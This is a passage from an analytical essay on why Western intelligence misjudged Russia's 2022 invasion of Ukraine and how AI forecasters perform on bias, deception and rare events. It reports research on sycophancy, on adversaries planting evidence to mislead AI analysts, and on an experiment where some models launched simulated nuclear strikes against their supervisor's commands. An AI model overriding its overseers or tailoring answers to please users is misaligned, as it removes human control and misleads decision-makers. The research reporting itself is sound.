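The governments had much the same evidence about Russian troops. Even journalists could follow the build-up through commercial satellite pictures and social media posts. A senior French diplomat told Sweijs and colleagues that French military intelligence had seen "exactly the same thing" as the Americans. But the French lacked independent evidence of what Putin intended. Their services had focused for years on terrorism in Africa, while the Americans said they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. The Americans shared their conclusion that an attack was imminent but could not tell the French how they had reached it.

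The services also made different assumptions about what Putin would consider rational. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. They were right on the first point. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at about 300,000, including 120,000 dead.

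But Putin's decision depended on how much he expected Russia to lose by invading. In *The Effect of Psychological Biases*, another chapter of the HCSS study, Sweijs and colleagues write that analysts overlooked how little resistance the Russian leadership expected from Ukraine and the West. American officials had judged in October that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours, a belief that could make the likely losses seem small.

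A French diplomat told the researchers that his colleagues' mistake was to think their rationality was "exactly the same as Putin's". Analysts are often accused of this error, called mirror imaging, and the diplomat may be right. But Putin could have weighed costs just as the French did and still invaded if he expected a three-day war. In that case, the French could have corrected their error by asking what he had heard about Ukraine, without a theory of how his thinking differed from theirs.

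Distrust made the American warnings less persuasive. European officials still remembered the false claims about Iraq's weapons from nearly twenty years earlier. A high-ranking French officer said some of his colleagues thought the Americans were lying about having more precise intelligence and were trying to push France into something aggressive.

Several governments also had reasons to prefer the less alarming assessment. France and Germany were mediating between Russia and Ukraine, and their diplomacy would be pointless if Putin had already chosen war. Zelensky, who feared for Ukraine's economy, asked Biden in January to "calm down the messaging". He later said that causing chaos before the invasion would have let the Russians "devour us".

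French officials took some reassurance from the Ukrainians, who did not expect a large war themselves. The officials should have given this less weight, because Zelensky would have wanted to appear calm whatever he believed. They also trusted what Russian diplomats told them, although even a sincere denial is weak evidence when the person making it does not know the plan. The historian Beatrice Heuser, in her preface to the study by Sweijs and colleagues, says that the diplomats either did not know Putin's plans or were concealing them. She notes that in 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington confidently denied that there were missiles in Cuba because his own government had not told him about them.

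### When doubt was reasonable

Two analysts who both reason correctly can reach different conclusions if they have access to different sources or trust them differently. Suppose an American and a French analyst each start by giving a full-scale invasion a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Both think the build-up is three times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, so they raise their estimates to 25 per cent. The American also has a report of an invasion plan from a secret source, who would report one 90 per cent of the time if an invasion were coming and 7.5 per cent of the time if not. This likelihood ratio of 12 raises the American's estimate to 80 per cent.

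The French analyst hears only the American conclusion. If he thinks there is an even chance that Washington would say the same thing whatever its source reported, the conclusion has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and he puts the probability of an invasion at only 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that an unbiased analyst could have doubted in November that Russia would invade.

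Later evidence should have brought the two analysts closer together. By February Russia had moved medical supplies to the border, including blood, which keeps for only a few weeks. If moving blood was five times as likely before an invasion as during a bluff, the French analyst should have raised the probability of invasion from 37 per cent to about 75. Putin knew the Americans were watching and might have sent blood to make a bluff more convincing. But Pentagon analysts had pointed out in the autumn that the deployment was already larger and more expensive than a bluff required. A German official told the HCSS researchers that the blood "should have been a clearer message".

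Sweijs and colleagues are harsher, saying it is "no exaggeration" to call Western policymakers "blinded by bias". Some of the seven biases they identify affected what officials believed. Officials who had never known a large war in Europe found one hard to imagine, and they expected a limited operation because Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had been limited. Other biases affected what officials did, such as the fear that sending Ukraine weapons would provoke Putin. That fear may explain why a government sent no weapons, but it is not evidence that the government misjudged the chance of war.

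The interviews are good evidence of how officials now explain their mistakes but weaker evidence of what caused them, because the officials already knew the outcome. The researchers leave measuring and ranking the biases to later work. Their explanation is also flexible enough to cover people who were right, since they say that Poland and the Baltic states recognised the danger because recent history made it easy to imagine. Only those countries' record in quieter years could show whether they read the evidence well or always expected Russian aggression.

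Analysts who doubted that Russia would invade had some reason to interpret its troop buildup in October 2021 as pressure. That interpretation had been correct in April, when Russia massed troops, Western officials called it pressure, and no invasion followed.

French officials did consider the possibility of an invasion. They held several war games with outside experts on Russia and Ukraine, who thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely, partly because Russia would be unable to install a puppet government in Kyiv. The experts were right about the puppet government but, like the French analysts, they seem to have treated a good reason for Putin not to invade as evidence that he wouldn't.

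German policymakers had better outside advice available. Michaels collected 325 publications and media contributions by researchers at four German institutes and by four academics, dating from November 2021 to the day before the invasion. She finds that these experts gave steady, timely, accurate and convincing warnings. Because she chose people prominent in the debate, her sample does not show what share of all German experts expected a war. Experts whom policymakers had sometimes consulted told her that the government had little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. Some officials admitted that they had not been receptive enough to warnings from eastern Europe.

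Bias therefore explains the doubts that remained in late February better than it explains those in November. By late February, France had accepted that Russia had the forces it needed, and the argument that Russia was bluffing rested almost entirely on the belief that Putin would agree with the French about how much an invasion would harm Russia.

### A leader who may not have decided

The services may have disagreed partly because Putin had not yet decided whether to invade. The Intercept reported in March 2022, citing current and former intelligence officials, that he made his final decision only shortly before the invasion. In December and January, the CIA issued classified reports that he had not yet committed himself. It was February before the agencies became convinced that he would attack.

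Senior officials had concluded by early January that Russia would invade. That conclusion is compatible with Putin being undecided, because a leader can be very likely to do something he has not yet decided to do. Kahl said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to, which was also the CIA's position that month. The services could therefore agree that Putin was undecided and still disagree about whether he would invade.

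The evidence that Putin decided late is thin. The officials would not say what their evidence was, and The Intercept says he may have decided earlier. Several former officials doubted that the United States could listen to Putin himself and thought it had intercepted the communications of other people in his government and army. Such intercepts can show when an order reached his subordinates, but he might have decided months before. The Intercept suggests that a late decision could explain why the Russian army was so badly prepared, but the army would have been just as unprepared if Putin had decided in the autumn and told hardly anyone.

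If Putin waited to decide, the best estimate analysts could have given in December 2021 was a high probability of attack and a list of the preparations that would raise it.

Predictions of the invasion date were wrong. American officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. Doubters used the wrong dates as an excuse to dismiss the warnings, as Stalin had in 1941. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Putin would attack within days. The same day, journalists at the German magazine *Der Spiegel* described the mood as one in which the Americans and British were scaremongering while the Germans and French looked for solutions.

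Once troops are in position, a commander can order an attack at a few hours' notice, so an exact date is often the least reliable part of a warning. The Estonian service instead reported when Russia would be ready and what an attack would still require at that point. Its readers therefore had no reason to relax when 16 February passed without an invasion.

### Warning in public

Biden's government tried to overcome the doubts by publishing intelligence while it was still current. On 3 December *The Washington Post* described Russia's plan for 175,000 troops and published satellite pictures. In January American officials said that Russia was preparing to stage an attack it could blame on Ukraine, and that its spies were recruiting Ukrainian officials to take over the government. Britain's defence ministry published the likely routes of the invasion, which proved correct.

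The officials wanted to convince allies and the public, and to discredit any pretext Putin might invent. They had less success with the French and German governments, which still expected a limited attack at most. Publishing the intelligence did not stop the invasion, though nobody can say what it would have taken to do so. Sweijs and colleagues quote one former defence official who thought no threatened consequence would have changed Putin's mind.

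The early warning was still useful. From early December, a group of American officials known as the Tiger Team planned the response to an invasion, so sanctions and other measures were ready when it came. Britain and the United States also had time to send Ukraine anti-tank weapons and other arms.

Publishing intelligence can put a government's credibility at risk, as well as its sources. If Putin had sent his troops home, many Europeans would have concluded that the Americans had exaggerated again, even if the warnings had deterred him. Governments can also be tempted to publish weak intelligence. An American official said of later disclosures, "It doesn't have to be solid intelligence when we talk about it." Allies have good reason to discount what they hear from a government that does this.

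### Right about the invasion, wrong about the war

The services that expected the invasion were badly wrong about what would follow it. American officials warned that Kyiv could easily fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. American estimates put likely deaths at 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian ones. The United States reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted that doubting the Ukrainians' will to fight had been "a bad assessment".

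Analysts can count tanks from a photograph, but morale, training and command are much harder to judge before a war. American intelligence also knew more about Russia than about Ukraine, according to secret documents that leaked in 2023. The collapse of the Afghan army in August 2021 may have made analysts reluctant to predict that another American partner would hold out.

They also assumed that Russia would fight competently. A French officer said he and his colleagues had expected it to follow Western doctrine and open with huge strikes across Ukraine. Instead, Russian commanders limited their bombardment to spare buildings they expected to occupy, brought only about four days' worth of supplies and failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences. Some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. Even analysts who judged the Russian army's capabilities well would have overestimated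 how it would perform unless they knew how bad its plan was.

This mistake influenced policy. French officials ruled out sending weapons partly because they did not think Ukraine could use them for long enough to matter. An American official called it "a failure of the imagination" that nobody had expected Ukraine to defend itself. More arms might have arrived sooner if officials had expected it to.

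The error may have helped the Americans forecast the invasion. An analyst who thought Ukraine would collapse in a few days could easily see why Putin would attack. One who knew how hard the Ukrainians would fight might have leaned toward the French view, unless he kept his own estimate of Ukrainian resistance separate from Putin's.

### What Putin expected

Russian intelligence had many agents in Ukraine, including inside the Ukrainian security service, the SBU. According to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, it also studied political attitudes there shortly before the invasion, and it seems to have found much discontent with the government. Putin apparently took this as a sign that Ukrainians would not resist. But people who dislike their president may still fight an invader, and their answers in peacetime are poor evidence of what they will do during an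 invasion. Pro-Russian Ukrainians living in Moscow, who stood to gain from an invasion, may also have encouraged Putin.

The Kremlin also expected the West to do little. At a televised meeting of Russia's security council three days before the invasion, the former president Dmitry Medvedev said that Western governments would eventually ask to resume relations, as they had after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, because Russia mattered more to them than Ukraine did. This mistake was more reasonable, because the West had responded weakly in 2008 and 2014, Germany relied on Russian gas, and Biden had said publicly that he would not send troops.

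Many people blame Putin's misjudgment of Ukraine on his subordinates' fear of him. At a meeting shortly before the invasion, Putin humiliated the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, until Naryshkin reluctantly supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Jeremy Fleming, who then ran Britain's signals intelligence agency, thought Putin had created a culture in which nobody dared question him. In April 2022 Christo Grozev, of the investigative group Bellingcat, reported that Putin had dismissed more than 150 intelligence officers, including a senior general responsible for Ukraine, over unreliable and overly optimistic reports.

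The intelligence scholars Huw Dylan and David Gioe argued in *The Washington Post* that Putin had either ignored his advisers or made them afraid to tell him anything he did not want to hear. With Elena Grossfeld, they later called the wider problem the autocrat's intelligence paradox, in which a ruler may depend heavily on his secret services yet be badly informed because the services' power and safety depend on pleasing him. Stalin's treatment of his intelligence chiefs before 1941 is a good example.

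Fear is a much less certain explanation for 2022. Nobody outside Russia has published the reports that Putin read. If the dismissals happened as Grozev says, the officers may have lied, made honest mistakes, or told the truth and been scapegoated. Naryshkin's humiliation shows that disagreeing with Putin in public was dangerous, but it doesn't show what his service had written in private.

American analysts had no reason to fear Putin, and they also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so part of the Russian error must have been easy to make without pressure. Fear is more useful for explaining why the Russians were more wrong than the Americans. American officials expected an insurgency and thought Moscow might struggle to sustain an occupation, whereas Russian planners seem to have expected many Ukrainians to welcome them.

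Secrecy probably made this worse. The Intercept cites widespread reports that Putin kept many Russian leaders out of his plans. Andrey Kortunov, a member of a Kremlin foreign policy panel, said that he and other advisers had been sidelined and that the invasion shocked him. Officials who did not know an invasion was coming could hardly have told Putin what was wrong with the plan, and even a brave and accurate analyst would have been little use to him without being asked the right question.

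### Whether better analysis would have closed the gap

American and British intelligence services foresaw a major invasion months ahead, although Putin denied it and may not yet have decided. Their warnings are strong evidence against the view that capable services must fail when it matters most. The case also meets both of Dahl's conditions for success, since the warning was precise and Biden was willing to act on it.

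It is less clear how much better reasoning helped the Americans, because they also had better sources. The French had most of the same evidence about troops but weaker evidence about intentions, and they reached the opposite conclusion. A better analyst in Paris could have noticed that the argument that Russia would lose too much by invading depended on what Putin expected to happen, and moved towards the American view by early February. In Kyiv, a better analyst might have persuaded commanders to put more troops north of the city even if they thought an attack there unlikely. Better analysis would not have removed every obstacle, because political leaders held back General Valery Zaluzhny, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, when he wanted to mobilise faster.

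The Americans could probably have convinced the French sooner by telling them where the intelligence came from. But every person who learned about a source made the Russians more likely to find it, and if they had found it in December, the Americans might have lost their best evidence before Putin decided to invade.

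## How AI analysts perform on the causes of failure

The French officials who doubted that Russia would invade had seen much the same troops as the Americans, so better reasoning could have corrected at least part of their error. Researchers can test how well AI systems reason from shared evidence, and by the summer of 2026 the best AI forecasters were about level with the best human ones on ordinary questions. But these tests mostly use public questions on which nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster, so they are much better evidence about errors of inference than about deception or leaders who do not listen.

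### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for eight biases that psychologists have found in people. They wrote 220 scenarios that each invited one of the biases, then varied the details and wording and collected more than 2.8 million answers. Individual models gave the biased answer between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the time.

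The table gives the percentage of biased answers from the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models and from the two OpenAI models that did best overall. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Bias | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 72 billion | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: favouring what one already believes | 60 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Availability: judging by what comes easily to mind | 36 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
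| Interpretation: reading a meaning into an ambiguous event | 79 | 36 | 15 | 22 |
| Framing: changing the answer with the wording | 70 | 44 | 19 | 6 |
| Prospect theory: weighing losses more than equal gains | 59 | 37 | 25 | 19 |
| Anchoring: staying close to the first number mentioned | 44 | 24 | 21 | 28 |
| Overattribution: explaining behaviour by character, not circumstances | 54 | 33 | 11 | 34 |
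| Representativeness: judging by resemblance to a type | 57 | 60 | 47 | 28 |

Confirmation and availability bias almost disappear in the stronger models. But representativeness bias does not decrease with model size in the Qwen family, and GPT-4.1 still shows it in nearly half of its answers.

The good result for confirmation bias may not carry over to cases like 1973 and Iraq, where clinging to a theory did so much damage, because the test scenarios were much easier. In one example, someone with a fever assumes it is flu, a doctor says it might be a throat infection, and the model has to say which medicine to ask for. Israel's analysts had much stronger grounds for their theory in 1973 than this person has for assuming flu.

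Some of the models' stubborn representativeness bias may be sound reasoning that the test marks as wrong. Real bias of this kind would be a serious fault in an analyst who has to judge rare attacks, because it is close to neglecting base rates. In one of the paper's examples, the model is told that one of two people is a therapist and the other an electrician, and that one wears overalls and the other dress trousers. Knipper and colleagues count the model as biased if it picks the person in dress trousers as the therapist. An ideal Bayesian analyst would make the same choice, because electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do.

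The scoring also makes weak models look slightly less biased than they are, because it counts irrelevant answers as unbiased. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Adding detail to the question raised the share of answers free of availability bias from 72 to 87 per cent, but lowered the share free of overattribution from 67 to as low as 52 per cent. The fall could matter for intelligence, because a file on a foreign leader is full of details about his character, and Stalin's and Putin's opponents also had to judge the two leaders' circumstances.

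Some biases build up over a series of decisions, so single questions cannot reveal them. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had three older models repeatedly decide how much stock to order for a shop. The models overreacted to the latest sales more than people do in the same task, and GPT-4's orders were up to 70 per cent further from the best choice than people's. GPT-4o, a later model, came close to the best choice. An AI analyst with GPT-4's bias might trust its sources too little after one false alarm, as Israeli leaders did after the one in May 1973.

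### Level with the best human forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run the most careful live comparison between AI systems and people. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 AI forecasters (bots) answered 297 questions about events in the first five months of 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten people with excellent records, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions would not affect the choice.

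On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. For example, the bots score about −20 if they gave that outcome 49 per cent and the Pros gave it 60 per cent.

Measured against the Pros, the bots averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. Neither of the last two gaps is statistically significant, but that does not prove the two sides are equal. The spring figures are compatible with anything from a Pro lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Nine Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten still did in the summer.

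AI systems have also won in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies still calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The human entrants are not necessarily the best available, and a season lasts only four months.

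The third comparison is ForecastBench, which scores AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that in autumn 2025 the superforecasters led every model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

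This comparison is weaker than the one at Metaculus because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and admits that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line* points out that the human score on prediction-market questions counts for half of the total but rests on only 57 resolved questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters also object that if enough AI systems compete against one fixed human score, one will eventually beat it by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but these objections are sound. The Metaculus results do not rely on an old human score, and they point the same way.

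Much of the AI systems' strength comes from reading. The forecaster at Telling the Future says that an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that one read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Intelligence services have often failed at this kind of work. An AI analyst that could read the whole file might have connected the 2018 and 2022 versions of Hamas's plan, but only if Israel's agencies had given it both.

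### Copies of the consensus

An accurate forecast may add nothing to what its reader already knows. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system, largely by consulting the market, forecast American interest rate decisions about as well as the market did.

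*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* supports this concern. It compared leading AI systems with a simple rule on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The rule used no language model and, on market questions, repeated the crowd's estimate. Only one system, which updates its forecast as it gathers evidence, did significantly better than the rule.

Copying the consensus is sensible when the consensus is well informed. But it falsely reassures anyone who mistakes the copy for an independent opinion, as the Israelis did in 1973 when the Americans repeated Israel's own judgment. Before a surprise attack, the consensus is usually that no attack is coming, and an AI analyst that copies it will be wrong too.

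Using several AI systems helps only if they make different mistakes. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten highest-ranked bot makers who replied all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine used the same version, GPT-5.4. Sudmark might buy AI analysts from three companies and find that all three are much the same. Using more bots did not help either. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

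It is also hard to make an AI system argue against its own view. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, reports that giving copies of a model different personalities and combining their forecasts brought little or no improvement in small trials. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, when researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI forecasters to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast, the systems raised all their estimates without working out what the view implied, which makes them no more useful as devil's advocates than the human ones Betts criticised.

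### Rare and dangerous events

None of these competitions resembles strategic warning against a state that hides its plans. Most of their questions concern public information, such as prices, election results and company reports. Some are about armed conflict, but a few months of such questions will include few surprise attacks, if any.

Metaculus's scoring rule does at least penalise a bad miss heavily. Suppose it asked whether Norland would attack Sudmark within a month, and the Pros put the chance at 10 per cent and the bots at 2 per cent. If Norland attacked, the bots would score −161 against the Pros, which would lower their average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, more than the whole gap in spring 2026. If Norland didn't attack, they would gain 8.5 points. Over time, the bots would outscore the Pros unless attacks followed more than about one in 20 such forecasts, and no single season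 could show whether they did.

Some habits that win forecasting tournaments could do harm in a warning system. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots include the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is reasonable advice for a tournament in which two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolve "no". But a model that has already started from the base rate would count the status quo twice, and might dismiss the rare mobilisation that does lead to an attack.

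Over a third of the winners in an autumn 2025 tournament also limited how extreme their forecasts could be, so that a single confident mistake could not ruin their score. If Sudmark's AI analyst never went below 3 per cent, it would report the same figure in a normal month, when the risk of attack is 0.5 per cent, and in a month when the risk had risen fivefold to 2.5 per cent. A minister with a low threshold for going on alert would want to know about that rise.

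There is a little direct evidence on forecasts of unlikely but important events. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among a series of forecasts that underestimated AI. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20. But a series of misses in the same direction suggests that starting from past frequencies works badly when the subject is changing fast. Experts disagree, and some regard the series as one large error that need not recur.

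Ministers also need answers to conditional questions, such as whether Norland would be more likely to attack if Sudmark called up its reserves. In tests in about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Astral Codex Ten in late 2026 that they still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

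The clearest advantage of AI systems for warning is their price. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes up to a week, while one from an AI company costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price Sudmark could ask every month about every border and every mountain pass, including the ones its analysts never think about. But asking more questions produces more false alarms. If a system watched 200 borders and each gave a misleading sign in 5 per cent of months, it would raise 120 false alarms a year.

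### Why tests on past events mislead

Testing AI analysts on old crises would be much quicker than waiting for new ones, but a language model's training data may include how those crises ended. Ordinary training text includes accounts of Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, so a model's correct warning about Barbarossa would show nothing about its judgment.

Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not solve this. Fischhoff's students could not disregard an outcome they knew, and language models have the same trouble. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend not to know the answers.

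The model can also find the outcome during the test. If it searches the web for news from before an event, the search engine may return a page with the wrong date, or an old page that someone has since updated. The AIA Forecaster paper reports such leaks in 1.65 per cent of that system's search results. If a forecast drew on 50 results and the leaks were independent, 56 per cent of forecasts would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, so the true share would be lower.

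Some early claims that AI had matched human forecasters relied on tests like these. In one, an AI system scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly better than the crowd's 0.0952. The system beat the crowd only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts did not receive, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

A test on past events can work if the model's training ended before the event and it cannot access later information. Developers who kept to strict cut-off dates have often done well in live competitions afterwards. Intelligence services have never had such a test. When the CIA replayed the Cuban missile crisis in 1967, the participants all knew where the missiles had been. Israel could take a model trained only on text from before October 2023, give it the reports on Hamas in the order they arrived, and see whether and when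 it would have warned. The test would also have to include quiet periods, because otherwise a model that always warned would appear to succeed. Only the services have the files needed to run it.

### Planted evidence

In the competitions, bots faced muddled evidence but no opponent who planted it. Even so, they made mistakes that an opponent could exploit. Several bot makers complained that their systems mistook questions that were still open for settled ones and then gave near-certain forecasts. Norland could try to cause the same mistake by planting a few convincing reports that its troops had already gone home.

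The systems also depend heavily on what they read. Without web search, AIA Forecaster's Brier score in a live test was 3.6 times worse. An opponent that controls much of the available news about its army can therefore strongly influence the forecast. If an AI analyst follows prediction markets, Norland could also mislead it by cheaply pushing down the price in a small market on whether Norland will attack.

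Sudmark could measure how easily its AI analyst is deceived. Norland's announced end dates are no evidence of peace, so announcing one should not change the estimate. Sudmark could give the system a file showing a mobilisation, for which the correct estimate was 7.4 per cent, and then the same file with an announced end date added. Any fall in the estimate would show how far the system had been fooled. In a harder test, Sudmark could plant several false reports that agreed with one another, as the German rumours of an ultimatum did in 1941.

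### An analyst that agrees with its reader

Language models can also adjust their answers to match what a user seems to believe. This tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, is the nearest machine equivalent of politicisation. If a model's training rewarded answers that users liked, it may have learned to agree with them, even though it has no career to protect.

Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added biased statements to the end of questions about common sense, cause and effect, directions and company finances, all of which had a definite right answer. All four models they tested, including GPT-4, became less accurate. The models are now several generations old, so this shows that the problem can occur, not how common it is in 2026. Sudmark's minister could get this effect without threatening anyone, just by beginning his question with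 "Since this is obviously an exercise...".

The wording of a question can have the same effect less obviously. Knipper and colleagues recommend asking a model how much of something one needs, without suggesting an amount. Former American officials made a similar point about how analysts had framed the question on Iraq.

This should be easier to detect in a machine than in a person. The inquiries into Iraq had to ask analysts whether they had felt pressure, and could not know what the same people would have written without it. Sudmark could give its AI analyst the same file three times, once with a note from a minister who expects an exercise, once with a note from a minister who fears an attack, and once with no note. If the three estimates differed by more than chance would explain, the system would be responding to the minister as well as the evidence. The safest course might be to get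 the estimate before telling the system who will read it.

### Whether leaders would listen

An honest and accurate warning still has to persuade someone. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. On this evidence, AI systems might be good at the lapel-grabbing that Betts recommended.

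Leaders are much harder to persuade than donors, though, because a donor gives up only some money, while a president who accepts an unwelcome warning may have to abandon a policy on which he has staked his reputation. Stalin refused to believe his own ambassador, and he could as easily have dismissed an AI's warning by deciding that British agents had tampered with the system. Leaders who distrust AI, or the company that built it, would have another excuse to ignore its warnings.

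A persuasive system could also win support for a wrong warning. In the earlier example, Norland mobilises about 54 times in 1,000 months and attacks after four of those mobilisations. Sudmark's analysts warn every time. Each alert causes a loss of 1, but an alert before an attack averts a loss of 20. If the minister acts on 40 per cent of the warnings, Sudmark has a net gain of about 10. If a more persuasive analyst gets him to act on 90 per cent, the net gain is about 23. But if an alert before an attack averts a loss of only 10, acting on the warnings produces a net loss, and the more persuasive analyst increases it from about 6 to about 13.

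Sudmark would therefore want an analyst that is more persuasive when the evidence is stronger. A human adviser who argues every case with the same passion soon becomes known for it, and an AI analyst could too. A published record of the AI's past forecasts, including false alarms, would give the minister a better reason to believe it than its eloquence would.

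## Which causes would remain for AI analysts and agents

How far AI would prevent surprise depends partly on whether it advises people or decides for them. If Sudmark's AI analyst warns of an attack, the minister can still ignore the warning. An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions itself, could call up the reserves without asking him. If Norland had an agent too, each system would have to predict what the other would do.

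### AI that advises people

Greater capability should help most with errors of inference, although AI forecasters' good results come from public questions, where no opponent was lying to them.

Some evidence seems missing only because nobody could process it. A much better codebreaker might have read the Japanese naval messages of 1941 in time, though modern encryption is far harder to break. But even a very capable analyst cannot recover what nobody has written down or said, such as what Iraq's frightened scientists had done with their anthrax. AI should therefore reduce the number of failures caused by missing evidence, but nobody has measured by how much.

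Deception could get worse, because Norland may be able to buy the same AI model that Sudmark's analysts use, try a hundred false stories on its own copy, and plant the one that lowers the estimate most. The Germans could not test their deceptions on Stalin this way in 1941. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also predicts that opponents will tamper with the data that military AI relies on. Evidence that is hard to fake would still help Sudmark, but no public test shows which side would gain more.

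Greater capability helps little in predicting what an opponent will do when the opponent has not yet decided. If Putin decided to invade Ukraine only in February 2022, an AI analyst in December 2021 could have predicted the invasion little better than a good human analyst.

AI could weaken organisational barriers, because one system can read what several offices hold. It might have told Israel's chief of staff about Hamas's plan when his subordinates did not. But agencies keep secrets apart so that one spy cannot betray them all, and a system that reads every file brings back that danger. *War Is from Mars* also argues that AI will make military organisations more complex, since people must find the data, repair the system and argue over what it should predict. The gain therefore depends on governments changing their rules.

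Leaders' failure to listen would mostly remain a cause of intelligence failures. After ten false alarms, a minister may refuse to pay for another mobilisation, whether a human or an AI wrote the warning.

As a compromise, some governments may have AI handle the easy cases and refer the hard ones to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes tests of when AI agents hand over a decision. The models differed greatly, and neither their size nor their design predicted when they would do so. They also misjudged their own accuracy, and a larger version of a model could err in the opposite direction from a smaller one. Giving the models more time to reason and telling them how serious mistakes would be brought their choices close to the best possible. But the tasks were simple yes-or-no predictions, which are much easier to check than a judgment about war.

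### AI that decides for both sides

An agent allowed to act on its own judgment does not need to persuade a leader first. Stalin could not have dismissed a warning that went straight to a system able to alert his troops. But a government might then be unable to control the system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 models. Some of the models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

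Each side would also still have reasons to hide its intentions. Norland's agent might want to look ready for war when it was bluffing and harmless when it was about to attack.

An AI agent's decision about whether to attack might not exist until the agent makes it. AI models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Suppose Sudmark stole an exact copy of Norland's agent and everything the agent had read. Sudmark could run the copy 1,000 times and find that it attacks in 2 per cent of runs, but it still wouldn't know whether the real agent would attack tomorrow. If both sides used such agents through 12 independent crises, each with the same 2 per cent chance of attacking in each crisis, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

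Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured this variation in eight models. They asked each model how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in 76 crisis scenarios. They asked every version of the question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of these questions. For 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

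Norland could reduce the randomness in its agent's choices until they were almost fixed. Anyone with a stolen copy could then predict what the agent would do, and a predictable player loses the alert game.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The fullest test of AI agents predicting each other is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

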